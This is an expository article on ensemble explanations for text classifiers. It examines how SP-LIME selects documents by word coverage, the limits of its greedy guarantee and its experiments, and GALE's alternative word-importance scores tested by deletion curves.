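# Ensemble explanations for language models: how to tell whether selected explanations show different behaviours

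## What an ensemble explanation is and why text makes it hard to check

An ensemble explanation describes a machine-learning model's behaviour through a small set of explanations of individual predictions, each chosen to represent a different way the model arrives at its outputs. The idea belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain models in terms people can understand. Researchers have mostly applied it to models that use tables of data, such as patient records or loan applications, and few such methods exist for models that process text. "Ensemble" here means a set of explanations of one model, whereas elsewhere in machine learning it usually means a group of models that vote on or average their predictions.

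### Explaining one prediction, explaining a model

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) surveys methods for explaining language-processing networks after training. Its running example is a classifier that estimates how likely a sentence from a film review is to be positive or negative, illustrated with real review sentences and invented outputs. The classifier correctly gives "we never feel anything for these characters" a 95% chance of being negative. It gives "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" only an 18% chance, although that sentence is also negative.

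A local explanation is an account of why the model gave one output for one input. For the sentence about the handsome drama, it might give each word an attribution, which is a number for how much that word contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a popular way of computing attributions. LIME makes many copies of the sentence with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a surrogate, a simple model (here a short weighted sum) that imitates the complex model near one input. Let f(z) be the classifier's output on a shortened copy z, g(z) the surrogate's output, and π(z) a measure of how close z is to the original sentence. LIME looks for the weights that minimise the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies, and it allows only a limited number of words to have a nonzero weight.

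Suppose the model gives the full sentence a positive probability of 0.82, which drops to 0.35 without "handsome" and rises to 0.90 without "unfulfilling". The sum 0.43 + 0.47 × handsome − 0.08 × unfulfilling, where a word counts as 1 if present and 0 if deleted, reproduces all three outputs. The weights 0.47 and −0.08 are the attributions. They show that the model made the mistake because "handsome" raised the probability far more than "unfulfilling" lowered it.

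A reader learns little from this about how the model treats other reviews. That requires a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves over a whole dataset. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both local and global explanations in terms of a simple model T that approximates the complex model f with low error. For a local explanation at an input x*, the error has to be low only for inputs within a distance r of x*, whereas for a global explanation it has to be low over the whole region of inputs that matter for the task. For the film classifier, that region is every sentence a reviewer might write, and a weighted sum short enough to read is unlikely to fit it. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter globally may not matter near a given input, and vice versa. In a lending example from *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026),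 an applicant's income may be enough to explain one decision but still explain the model poorly if the model's outcomes depend on combinations of features.

Averaging attributions over many inputs is an obvious shortcut, but it loses information. If "unpredictable" adds 0.4 to the score of a comedy with an unpredictable plot and subtracts 0.4 from that of a film with unpredictable sound, its average is zero and the word seems to play no part. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measured this kind of loss on 100 sentences, using attributions for components of a network's internal activity instead of words. Attributions computed for each sentence predicted the direction of a component's effect better than averaged ones did. They also seemed better at identifying important components, but that advantage disappeared when the comparison covered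 only components active in the sentence.

Some evidence from text suggests that a middle level helps. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) collected local explanations of a detector of machine-written text and pooled them by dialogue act, the function an utterance serves, such as asking a question. The pooled lists were more relevant to individual predictions than a single list for the entire collection, for every dataset, class and pooling formula tested. However, the groups came from a classification of utterances, so the result does not show whether the detector itself works differently from group to group.

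### The survey's argument

An ensemble explanation selects from individual explanations and leaves them intact. Madsen and colleagues describe it as a global explanation that combines several local ones, each representing a different "mode" of the model. They use the word informally, but a workable definition is a distinct way in which a model reaches its outputs, shared by a group of inputs. The film classifier might rely on adjectives of praise for many reviews, on negations such as "never" for others, and on the name of a famous director for a few more. A good ensemble explanation would show a review of each kind. If all three reviews showed the model relying on praise, a reader would conclude that it relies on nothing else.

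In principle, an ensemble could use any kind of local explanation, but the survey found very few methods. Most work only on tabular data, in which every example has the same columns with the same meanings. The survey cites three methods. GAM, from *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* by Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), groups attributions by how they rank the features. MAME, from *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* by Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), merges similar explanations step by step into a tree. *Guided-LIME* by Sangroya, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) narrows down which rows to explain. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues did test MAME on one collection of texts, 5,871 queries to an airline travel information system, but they first converted the queries into 128 yes/no columns.

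According to the survey, the shortage exists because explanations of non-tabular inputs are harder to compare, which makes it harder to ensure that the selected ones represent different modes. Its only worked example for text is SP-LIME, an extension of LIME that picks a few documents whose explanations together cover the important words. The survey notes that even SP-LIME treats text as a table. SP-LIME represents each document as a bag of words, which records which words occur and ignores their order. Each word in the vocabulary becomes a column, and a document has a 1 in the columns of the words it contains and a 0 everywhere else.

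Madsen and colleagues also conjecture that ensemble explanations are "hard to scale" as datasets grow and as more complex models acquire more modes. They did not test this experimentally or count the modes of any model.

The remark also treats two difficulties as one, though they call for different evidence. The first is the amount of computation, which is fairly easy to estimate. SP-LIME needs a LIME explanation for every text in the collection, and *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) says that a typical explanation of this type uses thousands of altered sentences, each requiring one run of the model. At 1,000 alterations per review, a collection of 100,000 reviews takes 100 million runs. The second difficulty is the number of modes. If a model had forty modes and a reader were willing to read only ten explanations, at least thirty modes would have no explanation of their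 own under any selection rule. But one would have to measure whether larger models have more modes, and more data alone may not add any, since another 100,000 similar reviews may only repeat the existing modes.

### Columns and words

Explanations that are hard to compare for text are easy to compare for tables. One of the datasets that Sangroya and colleagues use describes 303 heart patients, with columns that include age and resting blood pressure. If one patient's attributions are 0.30 for age and 0.10 for blood pressure, and another's are 0.05 and 0.40, subtracting column by column shows that the model relied more on age for the first patient and more on blood pressure for the second. Ibrahim and colleagues' method relies on every feature appearing in every attribution along the same dimension, and they restrict it to features with well-defined meanings. Shared columns also make it possible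 to count across people. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (2025) gives the example of finding that body mass index has a positive attribution to predicted diabetes progression for more than 65% of patients.

Reviews, unlike the rows of a table, don't share a fixed set of features. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) records that LIME's attributions for a table can belong to the columns of the training data, whereas its attributions for text belong to the unique words of the sentence being explained. "The year's best and most unpredictable comedy" and "we never feel anything for these characters" have no words in common, so their attributions can't be subtracted word by word.

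A bag of words gives text columns, but they are poor for judging whether explanations differ. With one column per word, "superb" is as far from "excellent" as it is from "dreadful". Two explanations that rest on "superb" and "excellent" therefore count as entirely different, although the model may well be doing the same thing in both. The reverse error occurs when a word is positive in one context and negative in another. "Unpredictable comedy" and "unpredictable sound" share the column for "unpredictable", so a method that compares only which words matter will treat the second explanation as a repeat of the first. A bag of words also discards word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have the same values in every column, although a network that processes words in sequence can give them opposite labels.

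Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some representations cannot express some behaviours. For example, no list of important image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. They also ran into the alignment problem with images, because a patch of one photograph has no counterpart in the next. Selecting explanations of images would require features that can be compared across pictures, such as colour histograms, and they left that to future work.

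### What a comparison needs

Showing that two selected explanations stand for different modes requires common units, a measure of difference, and evidence that differences between the explanations correspond to differences in the model's behaviour. A method can have any of these without the others, so it helps to check every selection method for all three, and to check how they change with more data or a larger model.

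Common units are parts that mean the same thing in both explanations. The columns of a medical table fit this definition, but words fit it only partly. A researcher could also use sets of synonyms, grammatical patterns or components inside the network. The choice of unit limits which behaviours the explanations can reveal. If the units are single words, a model's mishandling of negation can appear only as a weight on "not" or "never", which looks much the same as if the model simply scored those words negatively.

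A measure of difference reduces two explanations in common units to a number, and choosing a measure means deciding which differences matter. Ibrahim and colleagues convert attributions to absolute percentages before comparing them, which discards the direction of each effect. Two explanations that differ only in scoring "unpredictable" at +0.4 or −0.4 therefore count as identical, although a measure that kept the signs would put them far apart. LIME already uses a distance between texts to determine which shortened copies count as close to the original, and Madsen and colleagues caution that a distance between bags of words may not match distance in the model's internal space.

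Evidence about behaviour is the hardest part to get. Explanations will differ somewhat whatever units and measure are used, and not all of those differences come from the model. LIME samples its shortened copies at random, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME's instability across repeated runs is documented. Sangroya and colleagues cite a simulation in which the explanations of two very close data points varied greatly. Such noise could put two reviews in different groups even though the model handles them alike. Nor can the explanations be checked against a correct answer, because attributions, as Ibrahim and colleagues put it, "have no baseline truth".

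The evidence therefore has to come from outside the explanations. Researchers can build artificial data with known patterns, train a model on it and check whether the method recovers those patterns. They can also change the inputs. For example, if one explanation relies on "superb" and another on "excellent", they can swap the two words and run the model again. If the outputs hardly change, the two explanations probably show the same mode.

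Madsen and colleagues argue that the local explanations in an ensemble explanation and the algorithm that selects them must be validated separately. The ensemble depends heavily on the fidelity of its local explanations, meaning how closely they reproduce the model's behaviour (many authors say "faithfulness"). They find it hard to imagine a general test for all ensemble explanations. Either step can fail independently. Ten accurate explanations may all come from the same mode, and a well-spread selection is of no use if its attributions are wrong.

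Researchers have not settled how to validate even the local step. Three years after the survey, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, still saw few successes among explanations produced after training. They attribute much of the difficulty to people having no direct access to a model's logic against which to check an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks. This advice is relevant to ensembles because a varied set of sensible-looking explanations will probably impress a reader whether or not the variety is real.

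Selecting for variety has its own weakness, since it may favour outliers. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a related task, choosing a few training examples to explain a single prediction. If the same happened in an ensemble, the selection might consist of one review full of misprints, one in Spanish and one that is only a list of names. These reviews differ greatly from one another, but they need not represent groups of inputs, as modes must by definition. A check on the selection should therefore count how many inputs each chosen explanation represents, as well as measure how far apart the explanations are.

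How much of a model's behaviour a selection shows also depends on how many explanations it contains. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) used SP-LIME to pick six explanations of a classifier that sorts iris flowers into three species, and it calls the result only "kind of global" for this reason. It adds that picking more explanations may make the model harder to understand.

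## SP-LIME: choosing documents by the words that explain them

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced SP-LIME in the same 2016 paper as LIME, to help people judge a whole classifier when they have time to read only a few explanations. "SP" stands for "submodular pick", after a mathematical property of the selection rule. SP-LIME looks for documents whose explanations together cover the important words. It therefore compares explanations by their words, and treats two as different when they mention different words.

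### How LIME explains one document

The April 2016 blog post *LIME*, which presented the method to a general audience, uses the example "I hate this movie", with shortened copies such as "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I hate". *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software makes such copies. For a text with d distinct words, it draws a number s between 1 and d, with every number equally likely, and deletes s of the distinct words at random, removing every occurrence of each. The software repeats this 5,000 times by default and stores each copy as a row of ones and zeros, so "I hate movie" becomes 1, 1, 0, 1.

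Once the classifier has scored every copy, LIME gives the copies closer to the original more influence. For text, the weight of a copy is:

π = exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

D is the cosine distance between the copy's row and the original's row of ones, and ν is a width that the software sets to 0.25. For the four-word sentence, copies with one, two and three deletions get weights of 0.87, 0.50 and 0.14, and the empty copy gets a weight near zero. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the weight depends only on how many words are missing. "I hate movie" and "I this movie" therefore count as equally close to the original, although the second has lost the only hostile word.

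The next step limits the explanation to K words. Ribeiro and colleagues use Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so sets many of them to zero. They relax the penalty until K words have nonzero weights. According to its documentation, the current official LIME package instead adds words one at a time when K is six or less, and otherwise keeps the words with the largest weights.

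Finally, LIME fits its weighted sum to these K words. Each word's weight roughly predicts how much deleting it will change the classifier's probability. In an example from *LIME*, a classifier gave a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Subtracting both weights leaves 0.31, and deleting both words did lower the probability to about that level.

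There is fair evidence that these weights are right for simple classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew the correct words in advance. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's weights settle around fixed values when the number of copies is large. They also showed that, for small decision trees that test whether certain words are present, those words get large weights and all others get weights near zero.

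The same analysis identifies no principled way to choose the width ν, and in one of its examples the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The number of copies its proof requires grows very steeply with the number of distinct words, so the proof offers little assurance about long documents.

They also show that LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each, apart from sampling noise. If a classifier averages two components, one that reacts to praise and one that reacts to directors' names, a single explanation will blend the two. An explanation of one document therefore may not correspond to one mode, even when every weight in it is accurate.

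Researchers have since proposed many changes to the local step. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists, for example, variants that concentrate the altered copies near the classifier's decision boundary or replace the weighted sum with a decision tree. SP-LIME needs only a table of word weights, so it could work with any variant that produces them.

### The explanation matrix and the coverage score

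SP-LIME arranges the explanations in a matrix W with one row per document and one column per word. The entry W_ij is the absolute value of the weight that LIME gave word j in document i, or zero if the explanation leaves the word out. From this matrix Ribeiro and colleagues compute an importance for each word:

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

The sum runs over all documents, so a word that helps to explain many predictions has a high importance. They then define the feature coverage of a set of documents V as the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

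c(V) = Σ_j 1[some document i in V has W_ij > 0] × I_j

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. SP-LIME looks for the set of at most B documents with the highest coverage, where the budget B is the number of explanations a person is willing to read.

The square root can change which documents the method picks, although Madsen and colleagues omit it when they restate the formula. Suppose "boring" appears in 16 explanations with a weight of 0.25 each time. Its weights sum to 4, so its importance is 2. Suppose one unusual review has five words that appear in no other explanation, each with a weight of 0.25. Each word has an importance of 0.5, so the review scores 2.5 and beats a review that covers only "boring". Without the square root, the unusual review would score 1.25 and lose to the other review, which would score 4. The root raises the relative value of rare words,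 so the method is more likely to pick a review with unusual vocabulary. Other researchers have since tested whether either version identifies the words that matter most across a collection.

Computer scientists use functions like the coverage score for many selection problems. One is implemented in *maxCoverage.py*, part of apricot, a software package for choosing representative subsets of data. According to the file's notes, a feature counts as soon as it is nonzero in one selected example, and repeats add nothing. The notes recommend such functions for data in which each example contains only a few of a very large number of features, as when the features are words. The apricot version accepts only ones and zeros. SP-LIME starts from graded weights but also reduces them to a yes or no when checking whether a selection covers a word.

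### Two picks from five reviews

To illustrate how this affects a selection, the table gives invented LIME weights for five film reviews. A positive weight means that the word raises the model's predicted probability that the review is positive. All words except the four shown have zero weight.

| Review | dull | tedious | unpredictable | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Dull plot, unpredictable sound, superb cast" | −0.45 | 0 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
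| B. "Tedious from start to finish" | 0 | −0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| C. "A wildly unpredictable comedy" | 0 | 0 | +0.34 | 0 |
| D. "A superb drama" | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.48 |
| E. "A dull drama" | −0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Importance I | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With a budget of two reviews, SP-LIME first picks the one with the highest coverage. Review A covers "dull", "unpredictable" and "superb", for a total of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. No other review exceeds 0.9. The second pick is scored only on words that A does not cover. Review B adds 0.6 for "tedious", while C, D and E add nothing. The method picks A and B, which together cover all four words and reach the maximum score of 3.0.

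A reader learns the same thing from both of these explanations, that the classifier marks films down for being boring. SP-LIME counts "dull" and "tedious" separately because each word has its own column, although the classifier probably treats them alike. SP-LIME does not require swapping the two words to check this.

The selection also leaves out a real difference. "Unpredictable" lowers the score of the film with unpredictable sound and raises the score of the comedy. W contains absolute values, so it records both uses in the same column without their direction. Once A is selected, adding C does not increase coverage. By this measure, C is as redundant as E, which does repeat what A shows about "dull".

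SP-LIME leaves out review D for a different reason. It counts a word as fully covered if the word has any weight above zero in a chosen review. "Superb" has a weight of only 0.01 in A, but A still gets the full 0.7 for it, nearly all of which comes from D, where the word accounts for the whole prediction. The reader therefore never sees a review in which praise decides the outcome, and the classifier presumably labels both chosen reviews negative.

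Tiny weights are likely in practice. Mardaoui and Garreau find that words a model doesn't use get weights that are close to zero but not necessarily zero. If a classifier relies on two words in a review and LIME selects the six words with the largest weights, the other four will hardly matter, but each will still count as covered. The square root makes this worse, because a word whose weight is 36 times smaller has an importance only six times smaller. The small example that Ribeiro and colleagues use to introduce the method can't show the problem, because its matrix contains only ones and zeros.

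Some of these problems might be fixed by merging "dull" and "tedious" into a single column, giving positive and negative weights separate columns, and treating weights below 0.05 as zero. With all three changes, A is still picked first, at about 1.63, but the second pick is D, which adds 0.69, rather than C, which adds 0.58. The two explanations would then show one review that the classifier scores lower because of words about boredom and one that it scores higher because of praise. But someone has to decide which words are synonyms for this classifier and how small a weight to ignore, and W does not contain the evidence about the classifier needed to make those decisions.

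Ribeiro and colleagues describe the documents they pick as representative and non-redundant, and by "non-redundant" they mean that the explanations don't repeat the same features. Madsen and colleagues go further in their caption for an invented matrix that illustrates SP-LIME, where they describe the selected rows as representing the model's different modes. The five reviews above show that high coverage alone doesn't justify that interpretation.

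### What the greedy algorithm guarantees

Comparing every possible selection is impractical even for a modest collection, since 1,000 documents allow about 1.4 quadrillion selections of six. The problem is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case of it quickly. SP-LIME therefore uses a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the document that increases coverage most, until it has B documents. To choose six documents from 1,000, it computes fewer than 6,000 gains in coverage.

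This shortcut works reasonably well because coverage is submodular, meaning that a document never adds more to a larger selection than it would to a smaller one contained in it. For example, "tedious" adds 0.6 to coverage the first time it appears and nothing afterwards. Submodularity implies a lower limit on how well the greedy algorithm does.

If the best possible B documents have coverage OPT and the greedy selection has so far reached coverage C, the shortfall is OPT − C. Adding all B of the best documents would raise coverage by at least this amount, so at least one of them must add at least (OPT − C)/B on its own. The greedy algorithm picks a document at least as good as that one. Each pick therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/B of the previous shortfall, and after B picks the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/B)^B × OPT. This is always less than OPT/e, where e is about 2.718, so the greedy selection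 achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. With six picks, the guaranteed minimum is slightly higher, at about 67%.

The greedy algorithm does not always find the best set of documents. Suppose two documents each cover words worth 5, with no words in common, and a third covers words worth 6, sharing words worth 3 with each of the other two. The best pair scores 10. The greedy algorithm picks the third document first, and then either of the others adds only 2, for a total of 8.

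The guarantee is relative to the best selection of the same size, so a selection that meets it can still cover little of the vocabulary. If the important words in a collection are worth 100 in total and the best six documents cover 20, the guarantee ensures only about 13. It also does not ensure that the importance scores are right or that different words correspond to different behaviour. In the example with five reviews, the greedy algorithm reached 100% of the best possible score but still showed the same behaviour twice.

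*Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) reports a study in which 100 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of explanations. The study used submodular pick to choose the ten reviews in each tutorial, so that the examples would cover important features of the task, and the paper cites the 1 − 1/e guarantee in support. The tutorials contained different reviews for different explanation methods, except for two variants that shared a set. This illustrates that the selection depends on the weights in W, so a different explanation method can yield a different "representative" set of documents even if the classifier stays the same.

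### Experiments with simulated and human readers

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments on text that compared submodular pick with choosing documents at random. Each measured whether the selected explanations helped someone complete a task.

The first used a computer program in place of a person. The researchers took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews and added ten artificial words. In the training and validation data, each artificial word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other, so a classifier could use it to help tell the classes apart. In the test data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes, so it no longer helped. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests, which combine many decision trees, until they had two with accuracies within 0.1% of each other on the validation data but at least 5% apart on the test data.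 Validation accuracy therefore could not show which was better.

The simulated reader received B explanations and marked every artificial word in them as untrustworthy. It then estimated how many of each classifier's predictions depended on the marked words and chose the classifier with fewer. Over 800 runs, the reader chose the better classifier more often with LIME explanations selected by submodular pick than with any other combination of explanation and selection method. The advantage over LIME explanations of random documents was especially large when the reader saw only a few explanations.

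This is good evidence that the selection exposes more suspicious words per explanation. It is much weaker evidence about modes, because the task rewards what the coverage score already maximises. The reader benefits from each new artificial word but not from seeing one again. The ten words also exemplify a single kind of fault, an accidental link between a meaningless word and a label. A selection that revealed all ten would do very well in this experiment, but a person might reasonably say it had found only one way in which the classifier goes wrong. The published measure is how often the reader chose correctly, which doesn't show how many separate behaviours the explanations revealed.

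The second experiment used human subjects. The researchers trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. They trained one on the original messages, which contain email headers and authors' names that happen to predict the label. The word "Posting", for example, appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. They trained the other on a version with many of these clues removed. To estimate how the classifiers would perform outside the newsgroups, the researchers collected 819 web pages for each class.

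| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who looked only at the newsgroup test results would choose the wrong classifier. The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw the original text of six documents, with side-by-side explanations of both classifiers that used six words each. They then said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world and why. One hundred people took part in each of four settings, which combined two explanation methods with two ways of choosing the documents. The researchers modified submodular pick slightly so that it alternated between explanations of the two classifiers.

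According to Madsen and colleagues, 89% of people given LIME explanations chose the better classifier when submodular pick selected the documents, compared with 75% when the documents were random. With 100 people per setting, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but its size is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 4 to 24 percentage points.

Participants who saw randomly chosen documents still picked the better classifier far more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The misleading clues that spoil the original classifier are common, so one or two explanations that rest on "Posting" or "Host" may be enough to arouse suspicion. Most participants said they chose as they did because one classifier clearly used more meaningful words. They only had to notice one fault in a classifier, and didn't need to know whether it had others or how many messages each fault affected.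 Six documents that showed the same fault through six different header words might therefore have served them very well.

In the third experiment, people tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten workers each looked at ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers removed each worker's marked words and retrained, producing ten new classifiers. Five more people then did the same for each of these, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. None of the workers saw the web pages used to measure the results. A round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds leading to each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work.

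The classifiers improved on the web pages under both selection methods, but more with submodular pick. Along each path from the first round to the last, people removed 200 words on average with submodular pick and 157 with random documents. They also largely agreed on what to remove. At least half of the participants selected 174 of the 200 words, and all of them selected 68.

Here too the task fits the coverage score closely. Ten explanations of ten words each can show at most 100 different words, and fewer if words recur. A method that avoids repetition shows participants more candidates for deletion, which may account for much of the difference between 200 and 157. SP-LIME also treats similar words as separate discoveries, which is an advantage for this task. Someone who wants to delete "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP" needs to see all three, even though they all come from message headers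 and the classifier may use them in the same way. The experiment supports using SP-LIME to clean up a vocabulary, but a test would have to group words by their role to show whether SP-LIME's picks cover the distinct ways in which a classifier reaches its decisions.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers deliberately planted a behaviour in a classifier, but they did not use SP-LIME. They trained an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 people with training in machine learning, including one wolf classified as a husky and one husky classified as a wolf. Before seeing explanations, 12 people mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using, and 25 did afterwards. Researchers could test SP-LIME in a similar way on text by planting several different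 shortcuts in a classifier, each affecting its own group of documents, and counting how many of them a selection of six explanations reveals.

The classifiers in the selection experiments were also all simpler than today's language models. The simulated reader chose between random forests of 30 trees, and the human participants compared support vector machines. In a demonstration paper from the same year, Ribeiro and colleagues made SP-LIME available for further tasks, including detecting politeness and judging film reviews, and for neural networks that read words in sequence. That paper describes the software and reports no new measurements.

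### More documents and larger models

More documents bring more words, including names, misspellings and synonyms, and each new word that appears in an explanation adds a column. With a fixed budget, the selection will then usually cover a smaller share of the total importance. This decline may be unrelated to the classifier's behaviour. For example, a thousand more reviews that call films "dreary", "plodding" or "lifeless" could lower the share without adding a mode.

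To save computation, the LIME package explains only a sample of the documents. By default, it draws 1,000 at random, whatever the size of the collection, and returns five explanations. If a mode accounts for one document in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no example of it, and then no selection rule could recover it. In a collection of a million reviews, that mode would govern about 1,000 predictions.

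Replacing a small classifier with a large one does not by itself add columns to W, because the columns come from the documents. If the large classifier has more modes, they can show up only as different words in the explanations or different weights on the same words. Once a selection covers a word, SP-LIME ignores any difference in that word's weight between documents, so it cannot detect modes that use the same words in different ways. Behaviour that depends on word order is especially hard to capture. The LIME package can give each position in a text its own weight, so that a word may matter the first time it appears and not the second. But the third word of one review has no particular relation to the third word of another, so using positions as columns would lose the units that documents share, which make the selection possible.

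SP-LIME also assumes a model that assigns a label to a text. Madsen and colleagues note that LIME can explain each word that a text-generating model produces, but SP-LIME has no rule for combining those explanations. A 200-word answer would yield 200 explanations, and SP-LIME doesn't specify whether they form one row of the matrix or 200.

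## GALE: testing which words matter across a whole collection

SP-LIME picks documents that cover the most important words, so any error in its importance scores carries over to the selection. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the selected documents with random ones but did not test the scores separately. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas tested them in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (2019). They also proposed other formulas for combining local explanations into a score for each word, which they call GALE after the title. To test the scores, they deleted words from texts in order of importance and measured how much a classifier's predictions changed. Deleting the words that SP-LIME ranks highest had little more effect than deleting words at random.

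### Two assumptions about importance

SP-LIME calculates a word's importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights over all documents. Van der Linden and colleagues identify two assumptions in this formula: words with larger attributions affect predictions more, and so do words that occur more often.

The assumption about size is reasonable within one explanation, but less so across documents. The weights in an explanation add up to roughly the classifier's output, so their size depends on that output and on how many words share it. If three words share a probability of 0.90, their weights average 0.30, but if fifteen words share it, they average 0.06.

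The assumption about frequency fails for common words. Hundreds of near-zero weights for a word such as "the", "and" or "is" can add up to more than the few large weights of a rare but decisive word. *DocXEval* (2026) found a similar problem in explanations of models that use other information about a document as well as its text. Very common words dominated its counts of the words with the highest attributions, for every task and dataset. These words may provide useful context when a model answers questions, but they should not distinguish between classes in document classification, so their dominance there may only reflect their frequency.

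### Two alternative scores

Average importance divides a word's total by the number of explanations in which it appears:

I_avg(j) = Σ_i |W_ij| / (number of documents with W_ij ≠ 0)

With averaging, a word no longer scores higher just because it appears often. However, averaging works best when a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. If "goalie" determines predictions about hockey but barely matters in posts on other subjects, those other posts lower its average.

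Homogeneity-weighted importance starts from SP-LIME's score and lowers it for words whose attributions spread over several classes. The calculation groups documents by the class that the classifier assigned to them and computes SP-LIME's importance for the word within each group. Dividing each result by their total gives shares p_cj that add up to 1. The next step is to compute the entropy of these shares:

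H_j = −Σ_c p_cj × log(p_cj)

Entropy measures evenness. It is zero when one class has the whole share and highest when all classes have equal shares. The final score is:

I_hom(j) = (1 − (H_j − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)) × I_j

H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word in the collection. The word with the lowest entropy keeps its full importance, and the importance of the word with the highest entropy drops to zero.

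The table shows all three scores for two words in an invented collection of film reviews. The two words are assumed to have the highest and lowest entropies in the collection.

| | "the" | "riveting" |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that contain the word | 400 | 4 |
| Absolute weight in each | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Predicted classes of these reviews | 200 positive, 200 negative | 4 positive |
| SP-LIME's importance | √4.00 = 2.0 | √1.44 = 1.2 |
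| Average importance | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Homogeneity-weighted importance | 0 | 1.2 |

SP-LIME's score ranks "the" above "riveting", although deleting "the" from a review changes the probability by only about one percentage point, while deleting "riveting" changes it by about 36. Both alternatives rank "riveting" above "the".

Average importance doesn't reflect how many documents a word affects, so a misspelling that appears once with a weight of 0.40 would outrank "riveting". Homogeneity weighting heavily penalises words that matter to both classes when there are only two. If the classifier had labelled one of the four "riveting" reviews negative, the shares would be 63% and 37%, the entropy would be 0.66, and the word's importance would fall from 1.2 to about 0.06.

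Homogeneity-weighted importance can give a low score to a word because the classifier uses it in two ways, so a reader looking for different modes could miss it. "Unpredictable" counts in favour of a comedy and against a film with bad sound, so its attributions spread over both classes and its score is close to zero.

### The removal test

Van der Linden and colleagues adapted a standard test of local explanations, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The usual version deletes the words that a document's own explanation ranks highest. Theirs deletes words from each document in the order of the global ranking. After each deletion, they ran the classifier again and recorded how far the probability of the originally predicted class had fallen. With f(x) for that probability and xᵏ for the document without its k highest-ranking words, the score after K deletions is:

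AOPC_global(K) = average over documents of [Σ_{k=0..K} (f(x) − f(xᵏ))] / (K + 1)

Suppose a sentence starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.60 after one deletion and 0.50 after two. The drops are 0, 0.30 and 0.40, so its score at K = 2 is their average, about 0.23. A good ranking should produce a high curve that rises steeply at the start, because the most influential words are deleted first.

The researchers ran the test on two tasks:

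| | Sentiment | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp | about 20,000 posts |
| Classes | 2 | 20 |
| Classifier | LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence | convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | about 0.75 |
| Most words deleted per text | 20 | 50 |

On both tasks, SP-LIME scored only slightly better than the average of five runs with a random order. Its curve started no more steeply than the random one, so the words it ranked highest affected predictions no more than average words did. The curves for both alternatives were higher and rose much faster at the start. Average importance did slightly better on the sentiment sentences, and homogeneity-weighted importance produced the steeper curve on the newsgroup posts.

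The researchers suggest that this difference comes from the number of classes. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so every explanation covers both. With twenty, an explanation covers only the predicted class, and a word that is decisive for one newsgroup can be hidden by its low weights in posts from the others. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in network, subject and text length, and the experiment did not vary these separately.

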